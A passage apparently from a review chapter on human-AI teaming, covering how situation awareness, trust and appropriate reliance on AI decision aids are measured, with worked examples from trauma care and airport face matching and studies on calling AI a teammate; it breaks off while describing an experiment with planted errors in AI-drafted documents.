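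An aid could help most with projection, because a program can combine many trends faster than a person can, but its projections are easy to misread. For example, a model trained on past patients who nearly all received blood promptly may correctly predict that a child with these injuries will survive, but the prediction holds only if someone gives the child blood.

An aid that does more of the work can also leave the person "out of the loop". They notice less because they look at the evidence less often, think about it less actively, and may have a display that shows little of what the system is doing. An officer who reads "match" before looking at either face may never properly compare them. This does no harm while the system is right, and the person finds out how little they have noticed only when they have to take over, as the crew of Air France 447 did.

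Awareness can also shift from one thing to another. Endsley, in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, distinguishes awareness of the task, of the AI agent and of the teamwork. A doctor who keeps checking whether the aid's recommendation has changed may be very aware of the aid and less aware of the child. An evaluation that measured only awareness of the aid would record this as an improvement.

### Measuring awareness

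A researcher can freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions such as "What is the blood pressure?", "What is causing it?" and "What will it be in five minutes?" Comparing the answers with the simulation's records gives an objective score at each level. But the method can't be used during real patient care, which can't be paused. It also relies on memory, and a person who knows where to find a number has little reason to memorise it. Finally, it assumes that the researcher knows in advance what matters. Stanton and colleagues point out that experts often work with a simpler picture of a situation than novices do, so a long list of questions about details could underrate the experts.

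Probes during the task measure awareness without interrupting the work. A colleague or a recorded voice asks whether the patient's pulse is rising, and the researcher records whether the answer is correct and how long it takes. The displays stay visible, so people can answer correctly if they know where to look. But the question directs their attention to the pulse, and a slow answer may mean only that the person was busy.

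Planting a disruption, such as the loose sensor, tests whether people notice a problem that nobody has asked them about. The researcher records who detects it, who passes the information on and what the team does. This method comes closest to measuring what matters in practice, but it gives only a few data points per session, because people start checking for disruptions after they have met a couple. It also misses awareness that does not lead to action, as when a junior nurse spots the problem but is afraid to mention it.

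The three methods could give three different results for the nurse who thinks the pulse is steady. The nurse would fail the question in a freeze, but might pass a live probe by glancing at the monitor. Only a disruption would show whether the nurse looks at the monitor without being asked.

### Recommendations in a trauma experiment

Mastrianni and colleagues began by asking 19 doctors what a trauma aid should display. Seventeen wanted it to recommend treatments, and 15 wanted the patient information the model used. Only three wanted to know how well the model performed.

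They then tested two versions of the display online with 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers from six health systems. Each participant worked through 12 cases based on real injured children and decided, among other things, whether the child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. The researchers chose cases in which at least one of these decisions was borderline. A narrator reported the findings of each case over about a minute and a half, and participants had until 30 seconds after the narration ended to answer.

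Three of the cases had no AI support, and three had a display that only synthesised the information. The other six had the same synthesis plus risk predictions and recommendations, which appeared when the narrator finished. The researchers simulated the AI to control its errors, and nine of its 12 recommendations to each participant were correct. One participant had technical problems, which left 816 decisions by 34 people.

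| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision (95% confidence interval) | p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthesis alone against no AI | 1.26 (0.79–1.98) | 0.33 |
| Synthesis and recommendation against no AI | 1.80 (1.21–2.70) | 0.01 |
| Synthesis and recommendation against synthesis alone | 1.44 (0.96–2.14) | 0.15 |

An odds ratio of 1.80 would raise a person's accuracy from 50% to about 64%. Only the full display was significantly better than no AI. The synthesis alone may also have helped, since its confidence interval includes a benefit as large as the full display's, and its estimate was based on half as many decisions (204 against 408). The experiment also did not establish that adding a recommendation is better than showing the synthesis alone.

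The recommendations may not have produced most of the improvement. In 134 of the 408 decisions with the full display, the participant answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. Final answers that participants chose while the narrator was still talking were correct 64% of the time with the full display and 55% with the synthesis alone, although the two displays were identical up to that point. Part of this gap arises because wrong early answers that participants corrected after seeing the recommendation are excluded, but there were only 16 such corrections. Chance or differences between the cases may account for the rest. Accuracy also did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect recommendations (p = 0.47), which would be odd if participants were mainly following them.

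Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that conflicting recommendations prompted participants to reconsider. One emergency physician found such recommendations useful even when the AI was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". This could explain why the incorrect recommendations did little harm, but it can explain only some of the benefit, since participants changed their first answer in just 11% of all decisions.

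The displays did not significantly change how long people took to reach a first or final answer. In about half of the decisions, participants gave a first answer before hearing any findings from the physical examination. A recommendation given only after all the evidence is in may therefore come too late to influence anyone, while an earlier one would be less accurate.

Participants ranked both displays as more effective than no AI, and more of them preferred the full display to having none. Eighteen said they had taken the recommendations into account, but 12 had ignored them. Some of the 12 thought the recommendations lacked nuance or objected to knowing nothing about how the system had been trained, though few doctors had asked for that information in the survey. Others worried about legal trouble or their colleagues' distrust if they overrode the system. A junior surgeon expected to be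 more afraid of contradicting it in real life because they assumed its training reflected the best standard of care.

The experiment measured participants' decisions, not their awareness of the situation. A participant might have ordered blood because the display recommended it, or because the recommendation prompted them to look again at the patient's falling blood pressure. Asking a few questions about the patient after each case could have distinguished these two possibilities. Participants also worked alone at a computer, so the results do not show how the display would affect a team's awareness.

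### Transparency and explanation

Endsley distinguishes transparency from explanation by purpose, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Transparency supports situation awareness by showing what the system is doing now and what it is likely to do next. Explanation mainly gives reasons for what the system has already done, which helps people build a mental model they can use later.

A transparent trauma display might show that its estimate does not yet include a scan, that the blood pressure reading is four minutes old, and that the estimate will update when the next reading arrives. The doctor can use this information during treatment. The next morning, the team might review an explanation of which findings led the system to recommend a transfusion, which the doctor can use when a similar child comes in.

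The National Academies committee expects real-time transparency to matter more under time pressure, while explanations can affect the decision itself when there is time to read them. It cites a review of 15 studies by Wickens and colleagues, which found that transparency significantly reduced the problems of being out of the loop. In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016), people worked with a software agent whose suggestions could be wrong. Adding the agent's reasoning to basic information about its plans increased correct use of the agent by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding information about uncertainty increased correct use by only another 2%, but correct rejection by 14%, so knowing what a system is unsure of seems to help people mainly in catching its mistakes.

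Too much information sometimes had a negative effect, depending on the operator's personality, and displaying uncertainty increased workload in some studies but not in others. Some researchers doubt that busy people can evaluate an AI in real time at all, and would rather provide the information in training beforehand or in a debriefing afterwards. Some of the trauma participants moved on before the recommendation appeared, which lends some support to this doubt.

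Transparency and explanation also overlap. The committee's list of what a transparent system should show includes its reasoning, which most people would call an explanation. One doctor who saw the trauma mock-ups liked being able to "peek under the hood of the model" by seeing the list of findings behind a recommendation. That list describes the patient, shows what information the system is using and explains its advice. Transparency and explanation differ mostly in when people get the information and what they do with it.

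For a face matcher, a warning that one of the images is blurred would count as transparency, and a heat map of the features that led to a "mismatch" result would count as an explanation. The warning may be more useful while the traveller is still at the desk, because the officer can then take another photograph.

### Can an AI system be aware of a situation?

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, extend Endsley's account of teams to include AI agents as members. They add two conditions, role specification (everyone's tasks are clear, including the AI's) and role fluidity (members can exchange tasks when circumstances change). In a trauma unit, an agent might take over tracking drug doses when a nurse is called away, then hand the job back. After each exchange, both would need to know who had the job, because each could believe that the other was tracking the doses.

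Lou and colleagues' paper is a review and research agenda, so it does not test the extended model. They find that earlier research deals mostly with how people perceive and comprehend what an AI contributes, and much less with how they project what it will do next. That gap matters more for agents that learn and change than for a face matcher, which has a fixed role and always displays a result next.

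More controversially, they attribute perception, comprehension and projection to the AI agents themselves. They mean this functionally, in that an agent can interpret instructions, take account of context and anticipate what people will need. The National Academies committee similarly describes AI systems that maintain models of the situation, the task, their human teammates and their own limitations. It adds that "self-awareness" means only that a system tracks its own performance, and does not imply consciousness. Salmon and Plant (2022) go further in *Distributed situation awareness* and discuss the awareness of technologies and entire societies.

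Some critics deny that a machine can have situation awareness, because they regard awareness as a state of mind. Several of the older definitions that Stanton and colleagues collect support this view. In one, situation awareness is a form of "externally-directed consciousness", and in another it is "within our minds". By these definitions, a machine that is not conscious cannot have situation awareness, however well it tracks a patient.

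*Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a post in a professional society's discussion group, describes other critics, researchers who argue that AI systems cannot be teammates because they lack robust mental models and have limited self-awareness. Their opponents reply that search-and-rescue dogs lack human cognitive abilities too. This comparison is a good answer to the claim that a teammate needs a human mind, but a weaker answer to the concern about robustness, because search dogs cope rather well with unfamiliar ground.

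This argument can be tested, unlike the one about consciousness. A face matcher registers two images and calculates how similar they are, so it has a little perception (level 1), arguably some comprehension (level 2) and no projection (level 3). A working version of the trauma system would register vital signs, classify them and estimate the risk that the child will need blood, so it would have some of all three. But if a sensor came loose, it might keep producing confident estimates from a frozen reading. The autopilot of Air France 447 did better in one respect, because it disconnected when its data became unreliable, though the crew then had to work out why.

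The committee wrote in 2021 that machine learning generally performed simple tasks such as classifying images, and that projecting how a situation will develop requires a model of cause and effect. That description still fits a face matcher, but not current agents that plan long tasks and revise their plans along the way. Researchers could test such an agent's awareness of a situation much as they test people's, by stopping a simulation to question it or by introducing a disruption. They would need to compare its answers with its actions, since a language model can describe a patient fluently and then make a drug recommendation that contradicts its description.

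Calling a system aware without saying what it is aware of could mislead the people who use it. A nurse might reasonably expect an "aware" sepsis alert to account for a patient's dialysis. A list of the data the alert uses, and an explanation of what it does when a reading is missing, would help ward staff more than the word "aware".

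## Measuring whether trust fits the aid

An officer can give a face-matching system a high score on a trust questionnaire and agree with it about 90 travellers in every 100, yet miss most of its errors. The questionnaire measures the officer's attitude, while the agreement rate measures behaviour but includes travellers about whom the officer would have reached the same answer alone. A measure of appropriate reliance also takes account of whether the system was right each time the officer followed or overrode it.

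Researchers do not always distinguish between these. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and left out several others that reported only accuracy, agreement or how often people switched to the aid's answer. Even the 22 differed in how they defined appropriate reliance. Ten looked at whether people followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice, and another ten also considered what people had thought before seeing the advice.

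### What a questionnaire records

*Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2023) used two common trust questionnaires. Jian and colleagues' questionnaire has 12 statements about trust in automation generally, some favourable and some unfavourable. Chancey and colleagues' questionnaire has 15, all favourable, about a system's performance, how it works and what it is for. The two can give different results for the same system, and Salehi and colleagues suspect that the unfavourable statements draw more varied answers.

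Self-reports only moderately predict behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were more willing to rely on an AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so their ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to give lower ratings, so a low rating may come from someone who is using the aid carefully.

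Correct beliefs about an aid do not guarantee good use of it either. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke on an expert system, an early kind of decision aid. Information about the system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

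Another problem is that trust and accuracy are measured in different units. If a face matcher is right 95% of the time and an officer's trust score is 4.6, nobody can say whether the officer trusts it too much. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, doubt that it makes sense to compare a questionnaire score with a figure for trustworthiness. They add that a rating may partly reflect trust in the company that built the system or the manager who introduced it.

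One way to avoid this problem is to ask officers how likely the system is to be right about the traveller in front of them. The answers would also show whether officers expect more errors with old photographs than with recent ones.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

To measure reliance case by case, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer once, see the aid's advice, and then answer again. Without the first answer, an officer who would have recognised a traveller anyway gets credit for wisely following the system. The first answer also shows whether the advice led someone to abandon a correct diagnosis or only failed to correct a wrong one, which matters ethically.

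Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases in which the person's first answer matches the advice, because if the person then keeps that answer, nobody can tell whose judgement they relied on. If both were wrong and the person still reaches the right answer, Schemmer and colleagues count that as collaboration rather than reliance. In a yes-or-no task, this leaves four outcomes.

| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
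| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance |

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched, out of those where the person was first wrong and the aid was right:

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

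Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person held firm, out of those where the person was first right and the aid was wrong:

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance)

Each rate runs from 0 to 1, and someone who always knew whether to trust the aid or their own judgment would score 1 on both. That is only possible if the aid's errors follow some pattern. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if the errors are random and undetectable, the best policy is to follow whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the aid. An officer using a better-than-human matcher with such errors should therefore always follow it, which gives a relative self-reliance of 0.

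### A hundred travellers

Suppose an officer and a face matcher each judge 100 travellers. Both are right about 65, only the officer is right about 10, only the matcher is right about 20, and both are wrong about 5. Alone, the officer would get 75 right and the matcher 85. If the officer keeps every answer on which they agree, then

joint correct answers = 65 + 20 × (relative AI reliance) + 10 × (relative self-reliance)

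Here are four officers with the same eyesight and different habits.

| Officer | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final answers that match the system's | System's 15 errors corrected | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 0.7 | 0.5 | 89 | 5 | 84 |
| Trusting | 0.9 | 0.3 | 95 | 3 | 86 |
| Accepts everything | 1.0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 85 |
| Selective | 0.8 | 0.6 | 90 | 6 | 87 |

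If the cautious officer became like the trusting one, accuracy would rise from 84 to 86, but the officer would catch three system errors instead of five. More reliance can therefore improve results while weakening the checking. This happens because cases where only the system is right are twice as common as cases where only the officer is right, so raising relative AI reliance by 0.1 adds two correct answers, while raising relative self-reliance by 0.1 adds one. An airport that looked only at accuracy would see an improvement and might not learn about the weaker checking until the system got worse.

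The rate of agreement is even less informative. The cautious and selective officers agree with the system almost equally often (89 and 90), yet the selective officer gets three more travellers right.

Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. Suppose the ten travellers about whom only the officer is right are impostors whom the system passed, and the 20 about whom only the system is right are honest people whom the officer first doubted. The cautious officer then delays six honest travellers and lets five of these impostors through. The trusting officer delays two and lets seven through. If letting an impostor through is more than twice as bad as delaying an honest traveller, the cautious officer does better despite the lower accuracy.

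*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports an experiment that showed a similar trade-off. Explanations containing examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The sizes of both effects are very uncertain, with the gain estimated at 0.3% to 32.9% and the loss at 1.0% to 24.6%.

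A combined score can hide where a gain comes from. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single piece of advice and by 3.8 points when it broke the advice into parts. But participants overrode 40.0% of the incorrect advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was no sign that explanations helped people catch errors, though the combined score alone might suggest they did.

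### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

The cautious officer scores 84, one fewer than the system alone, which suggests the officer should rely on the system more. But the officer also accepted five wrong results after first judging those cases correctly, which is overreliance by the usual definition. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this contradiction often arises in published experiments because the usual definition does not separate how often people follow an aid from how well they choose when to follow it.

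They begin with the reliance level, the probability that a person chooses the aid's answer when it differs from their own:

γ = P(final answer = aid's answer | aid's answer ≠ person's first answer)

They then compare four scores. The baseline, R₀, comes from always following whichever of the two is better on average, here the system (85). The benchmark, R, is what a perfectly rational person would score by using all the available information to choose between the two answers each time. B is the real person's score. Rᵐ is the best possible score for someone who follows the aid as often as the real person does.

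reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the aid too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose for now that the photographs contain enough clues for a rational officer to choose correctly whenever the officer and the aid disagree. The benchmark is then 95, because the officer and the aid are both wrong about five travellers, which leaves no right answer to choose. The ideal reliance level is to follow the aid in 20 of the 30 disagreements, or 67%.

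| Officer | Reliance level | Best score at that level | Actual score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 63% | 94 | 84 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Trusting | 83% | 90 | 86 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 85 | 85 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Selective | 67% | 95 | 87 | 0 | 0.8 |

The cautious officer follows the system about as often as they should, but in the wrong cases. Teaching this officer which photographs the system handles badly could gain up to ten points, compared with a point or two from telling them to trust it more. The officer who accepts everything has no discrimination loss, but this is hardly a sign of skill, because they never decide which answers to accept.

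A benchmark of 95 is probably too high, because reaching it would take knowledge that the officer could have only in hindsight. Suppose the only useful clue is the age of the photograph. Twelve of the 30 disagreements involve old photographs, and the officer is right about eight of them. The other 18 involve recent photographs, and the officer is right about two. A rational officer would trust their own judgement for the old photographs and the system for the recent ones, and would score 65 + 8 + 16 = 89. Against that benchmark, the selective officer's 87 is half of the possible gain over the system alone, rather than a fifth.

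This rational officer would still accept two wrong results, and would score 0.8 on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Calling those two cases over-reliance would mean blaming the officer for bad luck. In real experiments nobody knows exactly what a rational person could have worked out, so Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit, which assumes the person already knew what is clear only in hindsight, and a lower limit, which groups similar cases together.

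Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agree that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but find that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

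In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than they were that even a rational person would have gained little by also using their own judgment, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together. Participants did better when told how accurate the AI was than when shown heat maps. Their discrimination loss was smaller, while reliance loss was similar.

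In the third experiment, participants judged the risk that defendants would be arrested again. They did better when they gave a probability than when they answered yes or no, so the form of the question can affect how well people appear to use an aid.

The framework and the two relative rates both judge people on how well they choose between two existing answers, which is a serious limitation when studying teams. Suppose the officer and the system both pass an impostor, but something about the traveller's manner leads the officer to take another photograph, and the system then reports a mismatch. Neither approach gives the officer credit for this. These measures therefore best suit a two-button screen, where there is the least teamness.

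### A trustworthiness checklist on trial

Agencies that buy decision aids often want a checklist that identifies trustworthy ones. The Multisource AI Scorecard Table, or MAST, adapts nine standards that US intelligence agencies use to judge their analysts' reports. Users rate a system from 1 to 4 on each standard, such as how well it identifies its sources, expresses uncertainty and considers alternatives. Total scores range from 9 to 36.

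Salehi and colleagues, who included two of the checklist's developers, built two aids, each with one version designed to score high on MAST and one designed to score low. The high-MAST version of Facewise, which compared faces, displayed the system's confidence, warned of expired documents and included a page about its training images. The low-MAST version gave little more than its answer. The team had 146 US airport security officers judge 80 pairs of faces, 40 of them deliberately difficult, with half the officers using each version. The other aid, READIT, summarised and grouped documents, and 23 government intelligence analysts used it to write a report on a fictional terrorist threat.

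| Measure | Facewise, high-MAST | Facewise, low-MAST | p | READIT, high-MAST | READIT, low-MAST | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAST total | 26.5 | 21.0 | <0.001 | 27.8 | 19.9 | 0.002 |
| Trust (Jian) | 4.62 | 4.18 | 0.023 | 5.11 | 4.42 | 0.119 |
| Trust (Chancey) | 4.26 | 4.00 | 0.188 | 4.57 | 3.73 | 0.135 |
| Perceived risk | 2.67 | 3.10 | 0.021 | 2.55 | 3.33 | 0.05 |
| Performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | 0.097 | 2.82 (report score) | 3.33 (report score) | 0.505 |

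The designs that users rated as more trustworthy did not produce detectably better decisions. With Facewise, the high-MAST group was two percentage points more accurate, but the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about four points. Officers in this group also took longer over each decision (13.3 seconds against 11.3). With READIT, analysts who used the high-MAST version wrote slightly worse reports, but the groups of 11 and 12 were too small to support a firm conclusion.

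Across both groups, people who gave an aid a high MAST score tended to trust it. In the Facewise experiment, MAST scores accounted for 31% of the variation in one trust score and 37% in the other. Salehi and colleagues take this as evidence that MAST is useful for designing and evaluating systems that people will trust. That seems fair, but the same people filled in all the questionnaires at the end of a single session, so some of the correlation may come from how much they liked the aid overall.

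A rating can rise without much help to the user, as one feature of Facewise shows. To meet the standard on alternatives, the high-MAST version displayed the probabilities that the two faces were the same and that they were different, both calculated from the confidence figure that the officer could already see. Officers rated this version higher for considering alternatives (2.79 against 2.33), although the probabilities added no new information about the traveller.

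More trust in the matcher was not obviously desirable, because it was right about more than 95% of the easy pairs but only around 60% of the difficult ones. Officers needed to trust it less on the difficult pairs, and Salehi and colleagues did not examine whether they did. Officers gave their own judgement before seeing Facewise's, so researchers should be able to use its records to calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance for each version.

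### Trust in the team and trust between its members

These measures all concern one person's trust in one aid. If the person and the aid are a team, a researcher might want to measure team-level trust, and Cohen and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Trust in the team is one person's attitude towards the whole team, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Emergent team trust is a pattern in how the members trust one another.

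People answering a questionnaire about "your team" have to decide who belongs to the team. Suppose a nurse would rate trust in each of three colleagues at 6 out of 7 and trust in a sepsis alert at 2. The team's average score is 6 if the nurse leaves out the alert and 5 if the nurse counts it equally with the colleagues. The team's trust score could therefore fall when a hospital starts describing the alert as a team member, even if nobody's trust in the alert or in any colleague has fallen.

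Telling people to include the AI removes the ambiguity, but Cohen and colleagues warn that the instruction may itself lead people to see the aid as a teammate or as human-like, and that asking repeatedly over a long study could make this worse. Asking about each colleague and the alert separately would probably be better, although the answers would describe individual relationships rather than the team as a whole.

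Emergent team trust is easier to picture in a larger team. A team of five people has 20 one-way relationships in which one member may trust another. A network model can represent these and track what happens when, for example, two nurses stop trusting a doctor and others then do the same. An officer and a face matcher have only two such relationships, and one of them requires the matcher to trust the officer. If it cannot, the only relationship left to measure is the officer's trust in the matcher.

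Some researchers build systems that estimate how reliable their users are, which Tielman and colleagues call "artificial trust". A face matcher might track how often an officer's overrides were wrong, and send that officer's doubtful cases to a colleague. An average of the officer's trust in the matcher and the matcher's estimate of the officer would be hard to interpret, because the first is an attitude and the second is a calculation. Artificial trust is also controversial. Some researchers believe that only humans can trust, and people worry that a system may classify them as untrustworthy. Such a classification would be hard to check, because there is no agreed measure of how trustworthy a person is.

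Average trust ratings can mislead even when all the team members are human. Four nurses who each rate their trust in the team at 4 have the same average as two who rate it at 7 and two at 1, but the second group probably works quite differently. Cohen and colleagues advise combining ratings in a way that fits the theory that team trust emerges from interaction, and a simple average may not fit it.

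Researchers can look for signs of trust in behaviour. For example, an officer using a face matcher might examine faces for longer after it makes an obvious mistake, then gradually speed up again. The officer's trust could have fallen and recovered, or a supervisor's warning could have slowed the officer down before a long queue sped them up. Cohen and colleagues note that even when people carry out a decision their team has agreed on, they may do so because of social causes other than trust.

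### Is reliance the wrong yardstick for clinical aids?

In *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025), Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues argue that researchers who evaluate clinical aids focus too much on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance ("TRAP"). In experiments that use these measures, clinicians usually accept or reject an AI's answer to the question it was trained to answer. Sivaraman and colleagues think such experiments miss much of what makes an aid useful or useless in a hospital.

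Clinicians often rely on part of a recommendation. A doctor may accept the suggested drug but not the dose, or follow the advice only because the case is urgent. Recording only "accepted" or "rejected" omits these details. The aid's role may also change outside the laboratory. Advice that doctors take seriously in an experiment is useless if the hospital's software displays it after they have placed the order.

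The question the AI answers may also be only a small part of the clinician's job. Sivaraman and colleagues object to studies in which incorrect AI diagnoses "mislead" clinicians, because on a real ward a wrong suggestion could still prompt a test or an early follow-up that helps the patient. And an aid can be valuable for reasons unrelated to accepting its answer, as when a doctor uses its explanation to justify a decision to colleagues.

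Researchers can address some of this by measuring reliance in more detail. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 233 people checked complicated factual claims with an AI. Some worked through the same steps as the AI, which let the researchers measure how much they relied on it at each step. Working in steps did not improve results overall, but it helped when the AI's advice was misleading. Performance got worse when the researchers also asked people to consider how useful each supporting document was, perhaps because this was too much work.

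The main argument for keeping reliance measures is that they detect harmful deference. Relative self-reliance counts the cases in which a clinician had the right answer and gave it up because of the aid. A hospital would want to know about such cases even if the aid also improved teamwork or saved time. Sivaraman and colleagues accept much of this argument, agreeing that well-calibrated trust and reliance are essential when error-prone systems do critical work. They want more realistic experiments, not an end to such measures.

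Their point about misleading diagnoses is also weaker than the others. A wrong suggestion may lead to a useful test, but it may equally lead to a harmful treatment, such as the fluids that Hart refused to give a dialysis patient. A study could measure whether wrong advice does more good than harm in the end. Until one does, it seems safer to count lost correct answers as a harm.

The objection about realism is harder to answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used participants without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. Measuring relative self-reliance also requires a first answer and a known correct answer, and often neither is available on hospital wards. If a doctor gives antibiotics because of an alert and the patient recovers, nobody may know whether the patient had sepsis. When a treatment plan comes from a conversation with a language model,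 there may be several good answers and no clear moment at which the doctor switched to the model's answer.

Asking for a first answer can also change what the researcher wants to measure. Salehi and colleagues had officers judge each pair of faces before seeing the system's result because their earlier work found that this improved accuracy. Officers in such an experiment may therefore check the system better than airport officers who see its answer straight away. An airport could estimate the difference by adding test images with known answers to the normal work and asking for a first judgement on a random half of them. It could then compare how many of the system's errors officers catch in each half.

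## What calling the aid a teammate does to trust and checking

An airport could introduce the same face-matching software to its officers as a tool, an assistant or a new member of the team. The name doesn't change which travellers the software gets right. A name that raises trust would lead an officer who already trusts the software as much as it deserves to trust it too much, but it could help an officer who tends to reject good advice.

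Researchers isolate the effect of a name by changing only how they describe an aid or its output. Calling an AI system a teammate sometimes raises people's trust in it and sometimes has no effect. There is less evidence about how the name affects checking. The most detailed experiment found no significant effect on average, but managers whose firms already list AI agents on their organisation charts caught fewer errors when they believed an "AI employee" had written the documents.

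### Higher ratings, or no change

The clearest rise in trust comes from an online experiment with 778 people, which Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues (2025) describe in *Exploring Trust, Acceptance, and Behavioral Differences When Humans Collaborate*. Participants worked in real time with a commercial language model on a task in which each depended on the other. The researchers introduced the model to some participants as a tool and to others as a teammate. Flathmann and colleagues report that participants given the teammate label trusted the model significantly more and used a more positive tone with it. Participants' earlier experience with AI also predicted how they judged their AI teammate.

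With about 390 people per group, a gap of only 0.14 standard deviations would be statistically significant, so a significant difference could still be small. Higher trust and a friendlier tone don't show whether participants noticed the model's mistakes.

Calling an AI a teammate may also not make people see it as one. Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026), in *Working With AI*, had people imagine a working day in recruitment or research with the support of an assistant. Of the 217 people in the final sample, 150 read about an AI system, described as either a teammate or a tool, and the other 67 read about a human assistant. Those who read about an AI teammate rated the AI 2.68 out of 5 as a teammate, against 2.56 for those who read about a tool (p = 0.30). On a scale from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate), the averages were 31 and 28. Both groups saw the AI mostly as a tool, and the label had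 no significant direct effect on team cohesion, the sense of belonging together as a unit.

Hoffmann and colleagues then compared participants by how they saw the AI. People who saw it more as a teammate reported much more cohesion (a correlation of 0.80) and more trust (0.60). These correlations can't show that seeing the AI as a teammate causes cohesion, though the researchers write that it "leads to" cohesion. The questions also overlap. Someone who agrees with the teammate statement "The AI and I together form a social unit" will probably also agree with the cohesion statement "I have a good relationship with the AI".

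### Seeing a teammate and being told about one

Three studies in *What's in a Name?* (Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson, 2026) help explain why a person's own view of an AI and an employer's label for it can have different effects. They focus on mind perception, which means attributing mental states to something. Its two parts are perceiving agency, such as setting goals and acting for reasons, and perceiving conscious experience, such as having feelings.

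The first study surveyed 751 US employees who used AI at work at least once a week. Each rated how much they considered one particular AI a tool, a support and a teammate. Employees who saw the AI more as a teammate also attributed more agency and conscious experience to it. Those who perceived more agency found the AI more useful, easier to use and more dependable. Those who perceived more conscious experience had more "affective trust", a feeling that the other party cares about them. These links could run in either direction, since someone whose AI works well may come to think of it as a teammate.

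The other two studies were experiments in which students read about a newcomer joining their team. In the first (485 students), the newcomer was either a person or an AI, and was labelled either "teammate" or "support". The label made no difference to how much mind students saw in a person. When the newcomer was an AI, students rated its agency at an average of 4.68 out of 7 under "teammate" and 4.35 under "support", a difference just short of significance (p = 0.06). Their ratings of the AI's conscious experience barely differed between the two labels.

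The last experiment (505 students) involved only an AI, which was called either a "teammate" or a "tool". This time the teammate label raised both parts of mind perception. Harris-Watson and colleagues then estimated how much of the label's effect on students' other ratings passed through perceived agency, and how much remained after accounting for mind perception.

| Rating of the AI | Effect through perceived agency | Remaining effect of "teammate" |
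| --- | --- | --- |
| Usefulness | +0.10 | −0.27 |
| Ease of interaction | +0.09 | −0.42 |
| Intention to interact | +0.13 | −0.35 |

Calling the AI a teammate seems to have helped the ratings by suggesting an agent with a mind, but hurt them in some other way. The harm was larger in this experiment, though the label's simple correlation with the ratings was not significant for two of the three. The label also influenced trust positively through mind perception, with effects of 0.15 on trust in the AI's dependability (through perceived agency) and 0.13 on affective trust (through perceived conscious experience).

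The split between the two columns is less reliable than the experiment itself because the researchers randomly assigned the label but not how much mind each student perceived in the AI. Students who like AI may both see more agency in it and expect it to be useful, which would inflate the first column and make the second look too negative. Harris-Watson and colleagues add that the remaining negative effects did not appear consistently across their studies. The students also never worked with the AI, so their answers are first impressions based on a description.

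In Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?* (2026), Harris-Watson suggests that employees may resist the term "teammate" or feel devalued by their organisation. This might explain the negative effects, but none of the three studies tested it.

### ALEX-3 and the planted errors

Managers who approve AI-drafted documents are in a similar position to the officer at the checkpoint. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft dated March from Boston University and the Boston Consulting Group, begins with a survey of 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart.

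About a week later, 857 of them took part in an experiment, and 813 passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. The human-resources managers got job descriptions and the finance managers got budgets. The documents were the same whichever of three introductions a manager read:

| Supposed author | Managers | What the introduction told them |
| --- | --- | --- |
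| AI tool | 261 | You drafted these with an AI tool that you recently started using |
| AI employee | 274 | ALEX-3, your AI employee, drafted these. It joined your team six months ago as a direct report and appears on the organisation chart |
| Human employee | 278 | Alex, your employee, drafted these. Alex also joined six months ago as a direct report and appears on the chart |

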